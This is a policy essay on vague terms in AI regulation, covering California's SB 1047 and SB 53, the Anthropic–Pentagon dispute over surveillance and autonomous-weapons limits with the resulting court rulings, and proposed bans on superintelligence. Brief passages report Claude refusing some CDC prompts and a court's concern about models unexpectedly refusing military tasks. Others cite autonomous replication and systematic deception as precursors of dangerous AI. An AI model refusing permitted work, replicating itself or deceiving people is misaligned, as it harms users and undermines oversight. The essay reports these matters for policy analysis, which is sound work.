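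Some members of Congress doubted that the necessary tests existed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August, and other House Democrats joined her in a later letter. The bill's campaign answered the later letter in *Setting the Record Straight*, saying that leading companies had already promised the White House to do such testing and that the bill did not require anyone to follow guidance that did not exist. The promises are decent evidence that companies can run some tests, but not that the tests would find every dangerous capability.

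OpenAI's opposition was more general. Its letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024).

### Reasonable care before an accident

Supporters replied that courts apply "reasonable care" every day. California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". Brookings therefore argues that the standard applied to AI developers anyway, and that the bill largely spelled out what it meant for them. If so, developers still have a vague duty despite the bill's defeat. If someone injured by a model sues, a judge will have to decide what care was reasonable, with less guidance than the bill would have given.

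The bill named four things to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the developer investigated and managed the risks. A developer could match all its competitors and still be careless, as American courts have long accepted. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them.

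The reply is weaker on timing, because juries judge care after an accident, while SB 1047 also required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. In an August letter, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, noted that auditors would be measuring compliance with "reasonable care" language before anything had gone wrong, but thought this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement.

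The bill partly dealt with this by making each developer write its own protocol, with requirements stated objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. An auditor could confirm that a company had run the tests it promised and acted on the results. Whether the company had promised enough would still be a matter of judgment, and the auditor would have no earlier court decisions about AI catastrophes to consult. Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards suggests that a standard is often cheaper than a rule for such rare events, but their rarity also means that precedents build up slowly.

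The bill limited the consequences of misjudging a doubtful case. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that Anthropic had asked in July for a bill that held companies responsible for causing catastrophes, instead of one enforced before any harm occurred. Under the final text, the main penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, apart from any damages. The text did not attach the same condition to court orders, so the attorney general might have tried to stop a release before any of these occurred.

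Nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers or safety engineers would disagree about whether a protocol showed reasonable care, so critics could not say how common borderline cases would be.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that he found the bill's application and consequences unclear, but he made no such complaint in his veto message (Newsom 2024). He did not mention "reasonable care" there, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

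He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for not considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. As a result, it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

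Newsom thought the threshold missed some models it should cover and covered some it shouldn't, which is a better objection than calling 10^26 arbitrary. But his point about where a model is used does not fit the harms in the bill very well. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous even if a company uses it to suggest recipes, since a customer may ask it about other things. The setting matters much more for the harms the EU's list covers, such as unfair hiring.

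Newsom's point about small models is stronger, though it does not show that a threshold cannot work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. California could have done the same. Newsom suggested considering a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size, which would have replaced the clearest term in the bill with one at least as vague as "unreasonable risk". Guha, Lawrence and colleagues predict this sort of dispute in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, arguing that a proposed AI regulation exposes more conflicts between goals as it becomes more concrete.

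Some people doubted that Newsom really found the bill too narrow. The blog thezvi suspected a political calculation. That may be right, but Newsom's stated objection still needs an answer.

### Computing power as a proxy

Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations by arguing that average performance rises predictably with the computing used in training. The largest models of early 2024 had taken about 10^25 operations, and tests suggested they were not yet capable of the harms in the bill, though there were warning signs. He therefore thought it prudent to start testing above 10^26. The Assembly committee's staff were less sure of the figure, because they thought a 10^25 model might one day prove dangerous and 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless.

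In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend computing thresholds as an initial filter. A developer can estimate how much computing a model's training will use before the model exists, and outsiders can check the figure. Neither is true of tests for dangerous capabilities, which require an existing model. Heim and Koessler accept that computing is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it to choose which models to examine and then base the precautions on the results. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

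SB 1047 mostly followed this plan. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have had to write a protocol and investigate the model, with safeguards that depended on the risk. Crossing the threshold did not make a model illegal or prove it dangerous. The bill would not have covered a dangerous model below the threshold at all, which is usually a more serious fault in a filter of this kind than requiring some paperwork and testing for a harmless model above it.

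Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base a threshold on. Smaller models often overtake larger ones because of better data and methods. Developers can also improve a model after its main training or let it use more computing for each answer, and a training threshold does not count the computing used for answers.

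Events in 2025 gave her some support. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so the training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. Yet R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The research group Epoch AI also estimated that training GPT-5 took less computing than training GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

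Both examples show that computing is a poor way to rank capable models, but neither shows that the threshold missed a model able to cause a critical harm, which would be much stronger evidence against it. A threshold can also come to cover too many models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. If most of those are harmless, regulators will have to raise the threshold or read many unnecessary reports.

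In the spring of 2024, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition predicted that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument, and in an interview the firm published, the investor Anjney Midha said the $100 million limit had the same flaws. But when California's legislature tried again in 2025, it kept the threshold at 10^26 and dropped the cost limit.

### SB 53: publication in place of care

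After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on large AI models. Wiener then wrote a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener's office presented it as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025) contrasts SB 53's emphasis on disclosure with the liability in SB 1047.

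| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Main duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm | "Mass casualties", $500 million of damage in some categories, or comparable harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
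| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, so people can now classify most disasters after they happen. The number does not help developers much in advance, because forecasting whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60 is as hard as before. SB 53 also set a higher threshold for property damage. A cyberattack on a power grid that caused $700 million of damage and hurt nobody would fall below that threshold, though it could have been a critical harm under SB 1047.

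The change of duty made a bigger difference. Under SB 53, an official can check whether a company has published a framework, reported a serious incident and done what its framework promised, without deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. But California gave up a general duty to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a company's framework calls for two days of testing for biological weapons risks, the company does that testing, and the model later helps someone make such a weapon. The attorney general could have argued under SB 1047 that two days was careless, but under SB 53 the company has kept its promise, and victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which has its own standard of reasonable care.

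Publication offers some protection, because competitors, journalists and customers can criticise a weak framework. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. But some vague terms remain. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, somebody has to decide whether it kept that promise.

The revenue limit is also precise. It spares small companies most of the work, but it does the same for a start-up that raises $2 billion and trains a huge model before it has anything to sell. SB 53 still requires such a company to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework.

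Legislators elsewhere have faced the same choice between a duty of care and a duty to publish. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, then moved it closer to SB 53 in amendments agreed with the governor. The choice came up again in Illinois with SB 315.

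## Anthropic and the Pentagon: "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons"

AI companies had complained that terms written by governments in Europe and California were vague. In early 2026, officials at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made the same complaint about Anthropic's terms. The company wanted to keep two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, and the officials said that gray areas made the limits unworkable.

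### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, with both limits in place.

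That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing laws. From December to early March, he exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

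On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut the company out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

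### The gray areas

In February, a senior administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* argued that there was considerable gray area around what fell into the two categories. The official said it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

The official's main example was the January raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An Anthropic executive had supposedly asked Palantir, a software company that supplies Claude to the military, whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, telling Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and that the talks concerned its two hard limits, neither of which related to current operations. Amodei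 wrote on 26 February that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict Claude "in an ad hoc manner". Lin, describing what appears to be the same incident, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use of Claude.

Still, a limit on a broad area of use raises questions about individual cases once somebody proposes a use near its edge. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the officials had a serious point. An officer with ninety seconds to respond to incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's lawyers, and a court would take months to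 interpret the contract.

The officials had much less evidence that doubtful cases were common. The limits had been in place for two years, and nobody disputed that Anthropic's government customers had praised Claude's performance throughout, apart from the argument over the limits. In the clearest example of Claude blocking government work, it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nobody has published a count of military uses that came close to either limit, and outsiders can't make one because so much of the work is secret. The Pentagon could have given two of its own lawyers a list of planned uses and counted how often they disagreed about whether the limits applied.

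Better definitions would probably not have satisfied the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Even a limit with no borderline cases would have stopped the military from doing some lawful things, which is what he objected to. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, combined the complaints about uncertainty and control. He wrote of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Clearer wording could reduce that uncertainty without removing the supplier's control.

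In practice, Anthropic had little control over a model once the Pentagon was using it. According to Lin, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model, so the limits were purely contractual. In a doubtful case, the military would have made its decision before any argument with Anthropic, so uncertainty about the wording would have been less likely to hold up an operation. Anthropic also might never have learned of a violation, however precise the wording. Sources quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* disagreed about how much Anthropic could see, and one believed it was enough to be confident that the military was following the company's policies.

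### What "mass surveillance" could mean

Wittes (2026) sided with Anthropic but made one of the most detailed criticisms of its wording. Writing in *The Situation*, a column on the legal site Lawfare, he called the government's treatment of the company "a gross abuse" but advised Anthropic to refine its limits. He thought "mass surveillance" was the bigger problem, because the Pentagon presumably already had uses in mind that this limit would prevent.

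Civil liberties groups constantly use the phrase "mass surveillance", but it is not a term in American surveillance law, and it covers both legal and illegal conduct. The Pentagon can legally film everyone who walks up to its door and compare their faces with pictures of known terrorists. Wittes knew of no law against filming road traffic from aircraft or satellites. But targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal".

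Some readings of "mass surveillance" are too broad. If it means any surveillance that isn't aimed at a particular person, a ban would stop Claude from helping to guard a military base. If it also includes analysing data that somebody else gathered, the ban might rule out studying vaccination records, or checking where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing. A reading limited to the bulk collection of communications is too narrow, because it leaves out medical records, bank transactions and DNA.

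Wittes considered using existing law to set the boundary. A ban on unlawful surveillance would add nothing, since the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. Anthropic must therefore have meant to rule out some legal surveillance.

Wittes then considered allowing Claude to help with communications surveillance only where Congress had authorised it by statute. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets agencies collect the communications of selected foreigners abroad. The programme is vast, but agencies must target individuals and may not target Americans. Under this test, Claude could have helped with Section 702 surveillance but not with surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. Wittes liked the logic but decided it didn't quite work. The executive order also restricts collection against Americans, under different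 rules, and the Act deals mostly with communications, so the test gives little guidance on satellite images or purchase records.

He eventually proposed three changes. "Surveillance" should mean acquiring information, not analysing it. It should cover only covert acquisition, so that openly gathered statistics on disease or the economy would be unaffected. And it should apply to every kind of data, including satellite images. Claude would then be barred from covert intelligence-gathering intended to collect bulk data on a large number of Americans, unless there was a warrant or other legal process. The ban would apply even where the collection was legal.

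### Three cases under Wittes's wording

The cameras at the Pentagon's door are an easy case. They collect data on many people without warrants, but they are in plain view, so the surveillance is not covert and Claude could match the faces. Wittes also suggested presuming that open collection is acceptable if it has nothing to do with intelligence, law enforcement or defence. That presumption doesn't cover these cameras, because they protect a military building, but the main wording already allows them.

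Suppose the military secretly breaks into a foreign telephone company and uses Claude to copy all its call records. Of the five million customers, 30,000 are Americans. The operation is covert, collects data in bulk and has no warrant. But the military wants the foreigners' records and knows that it will get the Americans' as well. "Intended" is ambiguous here, because it could mean either that the military aims to collect Americans' data or that it expects to. One more sentence in the contract would fix that. "A large number" is vague, because it is unclear whether 30,000 counts, and a threshold such as 1,000 would settle the question.

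The third, more awkward case involves purchased data. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Suppose an official buys a year of phone location data for everyone in Ohio, then asks Claude to list the people who attended a protest and work out where each of them lives and worships. Wittes's wording allows this because the official acquired the data and Claude only analysed it.

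Yet this is very close to what Amodei was worried about when he wrote that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Wittes left out analysis because he thought Anthropic should keep Claude from spying on Americans but not try to regulate what the government does with data it has lawfully acquired. That is a reasonable position for a software supplier, but it doesn't seem to have been Anthropic's. Wittes's wording is clearer than "mass surveillance" partly because it leaves out much of what the limit was meant to prevent.

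Another possible fix is to keep his wording and add a ban on using bulk data to build profiles of individual Americans. Claude could still count vaccinations or check an area for American residents before a bombing. Someone would have to define "profile", but the EU's AI Act already relies on a similar idea when it denies exemptions to systems that profile people.

### Autonomous weapons

The other limit, on "fully autonomous weapons", used a term that governments have argued about for years. Wittes quotes the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as saying there is "no commonly agreed definition" of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Anthropic's own descriptions varied. Its legal complaint referred to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", while Amodei described weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack.

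Both descriptions would probably allow a drone that picks its own targets while an officer watches on a screen, ready to call off an attack. If the officer is watching fifty drones and has two seconds to stop each attack, competent people could disagree about whether this is still oversight.

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing such weapons for about a decade, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues quote the draft text of December 2025, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This is close to Amodei's version, but it might include the supervised drone, at least when the officer never steps in. Shortly before the talks resumed in March 2026, states still disagreed about definitions, what any agreement should cover and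 whether they needed binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* urged governments to strengthen the draft at the March session.

The lack of an agreed definition hinders a treaty more than a contract, because Anthropic and the Pentagon needed only a definition they could both accept. Wittes suspected that they had no real case to disagree about yet. The military did not use fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei objected only to deploying them with the technology available then and was willing to help with research on them.

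Wittes raised one hard case: defence against drones and missiles. A system that shoots them down aims at machines, but falling debris regularly kills people, so it is unclear whether the system counts as "lethal". Anthropic could have dealt with this by adding a sentence on defensive weapons.

A sharper definition can also leave out important cases. Dorsey and colleagues note that the limit might not apply to AI that helps select targets for a person to approve. A weapon is not fully autonomous if a person glances at each target and approves it, but it may be about as dangerous as one that is.

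The Pentagon's own policy on such weapons used vague wording, so its complaint about vagueness looks one-sided. The policy required that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth's January memo apparently removed this requirement.

### Whether "lawful" is any clearer

"Lawful" has borderline cases too. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula determines how much harm is excessive. The Pentagon could still work with the term because its lawyers apply it every day and can give an answer before an operation starts. Dorsey and colleagues ask who interprets the law when a government and a company disagree. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government does, at least at first. The Pentagon's term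 is therefore easier to use than Anthropic's, mainly because somebody is available to decide what it covers rather than because it is more precise.

Surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out is often clearly lawful. Few American laws restrict what the government can do with data once it has bought or gathered it. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* points out that the Pentagon can already collect information ranging from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. Buying the Ohio location data would be lawful, and analyzing it probably would be too. Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would therefore rule out less than Amodei wanted, and defining "lawful" more precisely would not help.

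OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and according to Human Rights Watch it accepted "any lawful use". Axios reported soon afterwards that the deal did not explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data on Americans. In a memo to staff, later leaked to the press, Amodei called the deal's safety provisions "safety theater". His opinion should carry somewhat less weight because he had just lost the business to OpenAI, but anyone with the contract can check whether it explicitly prohibits the use of purchased data.

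Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI, told Axios that the department already had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons, and that the quarrel was more about personalities and politics than policy. He pointed out that Anthropic was willing to help make its models capable of running such weapons.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, which define "supply chain risk" differently.

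| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
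| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |

Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. She noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, and that the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude while the military was using it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

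None of the claims Lin decided required her to say whether the two limits were clear enough. Michael also said little about this in his memorandum. In the conclusion that Lin quotes, he complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", that the company wanted to approve operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press, but he did not mention gray areas.

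The appeal, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), concerned a different word. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the main question was whether Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that Anthropic already manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should require a bad motive because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority replied that the word does not always imply one. An Associated Press report on myMotherLode quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

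Katsas worried that Claude might not perform when the military needed it, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

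So neither court appears to have decided whether "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare" was too vague. The majority's reasoning would apply equally to a precise limit, because a model trained to refuse an exactly defined task will still refuse it. Vague limits could make the danger worse, though, since an officer who can't tell where a limit lies may not know when the model will refuse.

Anthropic lost the appeal because the court took "manipulate" to mean altering something, though the word can also mean interfering with it dishonestly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words suggested that it had other threats in mind. Kevin Tobia's experiment with the word "vehicle" gives this objection some support, since judges who had only a dictionary definition read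 the word very broadly. The court also read "manipulate" broadly. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the appeal judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the result in California. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but Trump's government-wide ban remains blocked.

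On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

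## Proposed bans on AGI and superintelligence: what exactly would be banned

A ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence is harder to draft than rules for a model already in use, like the military's model that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that does it far better. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody will if a ban works, so a drafter can't test a definition by giving two reviewers examples and counting how often they disagree.

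### Banning whatever could cause extinction

Some campaigners define what they want to ban by the disaster they fear. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez (2025) objects to proposals that define AGI as, roughly, whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez, who has worked as a lawyer for technology companies, points out that the law has to act before this kind of harm. A ban cannot be enforced if officials can establish a breach only after everyone is dead.

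That is a decisive objection to a ban on causing extinction. A ban on systems that *could* cause it is slightly different, because officials could try to estimate the risk beforehand, but their answers would depend heavily on whom they asked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down the phrase "serious potential risk" partly because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined crime, and officials applying this ban would similarly have to estimate the risk of a machine that nobody had switched on.

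Hernandez also expects companies to exploit loose wording. She compares them to multinationals that avoid tax in ways that are technically legal but defeat the law's purpose, and guesses that the multinationals get away with about 80% of this avoidance. She thinks legislators would probably copy the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which stops companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them in-house. The usual penalty would be a fine, which a rich company could treat as a business expense.

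The tax example supports precise wording less than it seems to, because tax law is full of exact lines and companies avoid tax by staying just on the legal side of them. A commenter on Hernandez's post who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority instead leaves some lines unclear and readily punishes companies that break the spirit of the law. The authority also publishes answers to companies' questions, the commenter said, but these answers don't protect a company that exploits a loophole in them in bad faith. Hernandez doubted that this would work in Europe without strict liability, and worried that companies would move dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The commenter replied that any global treaty needs a way to stop that, however precise its wording.

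### Precursors and nuclear treaties

Hernandez wants legislators to ban precursors, meaning the features of a system that make extinction plausible, and to impose strict liability for them. A company would be liable for violating the ban even if it had been careful and meant no harm. She offers three precedents. Under European data protection law, a company can be fined for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. A European manufacturer is liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. In the United States, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent.

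Data protection law can apply before harm occurs, but "adequate" security is about as vague as "reasonable care". Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still have suffered harm. Export control is the best precedent because officials can act before harm occurs and check a product against a list.

Her main model is nuclear arms control, which she says succeeded by banning concrete things, such as nuclear tests of any yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is a little imprecise, because the plutonium and uranium figures help inspectors decide how much missing material should worry them, and countries can legally hold far more under inspection. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. But inspectors can weigh plutonium long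 before anybody makes a bomb with it, which supports her main point.

Physicists also know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but as another commenter observed, nobody knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AGI. Hernandez makes a good case for defining precursors, though she suggests autonomous replication, scalable resource acquisition and systematic deception only as illustrations of possible ones. All three terms still need a lot of work to define. For example, computer worms have copied themselves without human help for decades, and a chatbot that flatters every user is arguably deceiving people systematically.

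### Slogan and statute

One reader asked Hernandez whether a campaign's demand needs that much detail. Supporters of the US assault weapons ban campaigned under a short name, and the statute supplied the details. It listed makes and models, described other banned weapons by their features, and restricted magazines that held more than ten rounds. On this view, "ban AGI" can be a good slogan even though a statute would need much more detail.

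Hernandez agreed that a campaign can be less precise than a law, but she objected to campaigners who can only repeat that anything leading to extinction should be illegal when a legislator asks for specifics. She credited some PauseAI campaigners with an answer, which was to halt development at the current level of capability. She conceded that she had overstated how many proposals define AGI by outcome, after a commenter pointed out that many use limits on computing or chips instead.

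Another commenter drew a different lesson from the gun law, arguing that much of it concerned how military a weapon looked. Powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles remained legal, so the precise list was poor at reducing gun deaths. If that is right, the slogan was fine and the drafters chose a bad proxy. The commenter would rather persuade American and Chinese leaders to ban a list of dangerous activities, plus any new route to superintelligence that the list had missed, and to back the ban with military force. Hernandez thought such a ban would fail because company lawyers would work from whatever the leaders had written down.

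The 2024 post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, by TsviBT, had already asked whether the definition problem ruled out a ban. The law often deals with things nobody can observe directly. For example, courts decide whether a killing was murder by working out what the killer intended and believed. TsviBT, who claimed to know almost nothing about policy, suspected that a ban might slow research even if people could evade it, because researchers want to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. But the post also raised the hard case of a company that says it is building a tool that is good at thinking and bad at acting.

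Hernandez answered that society can survive a court's mistake about murder but might not survive one about AGI. That is a good reason to keep well away from the danger, but not quite a reason to draw a sharp line, which could be just as deadly as a vague one if drawn in the wrong place. A vague prohibition usually does harm by making cautious people give up lawful activities near the boundary, which supporters of an AGI ban might welcome. But it would have this effect only on companies that feared the penalty, so Hernandez is right to worry about fines.

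### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a ban came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that had supported SB 1047. Its statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 32,000 people had signed by the time of thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

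An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on a podcast that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball called the concept "quite nebulous" and predicted that any statutory definition would ban systems people want.

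He imagined an AI that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better at law and programming than any person. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. It is unclear whether the Statement's description would cover such a system. If it were mediocre at persuading people and running a business, competent readers could disagree about whether it outperformed everyone at "essentially all" tasks. This borderline case is important because the system would be enormously valuable and might also be a short step from something worse.

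Ball objected to the conditions for lifting the ban mostly because he doubted anyone could meet them. He argued that scientists would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and the ban would stop them. If governments exempted one approved group, that group would have a dangerous monopoly. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

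The conditions for lifting the ban are also underspecified. A drafter would have to say which scientists count, how many must agree and how to measure public support. Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. The institute's polling found 64% agreement with the Statement's position, while Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. A treaty could name a panel and set a voting threshold, but it would still need to define "safely". Still, companies can obey a ban without knowing exactly when it will end, so unclear conditions for lifting it are less of a problem than an unclear prohibition.

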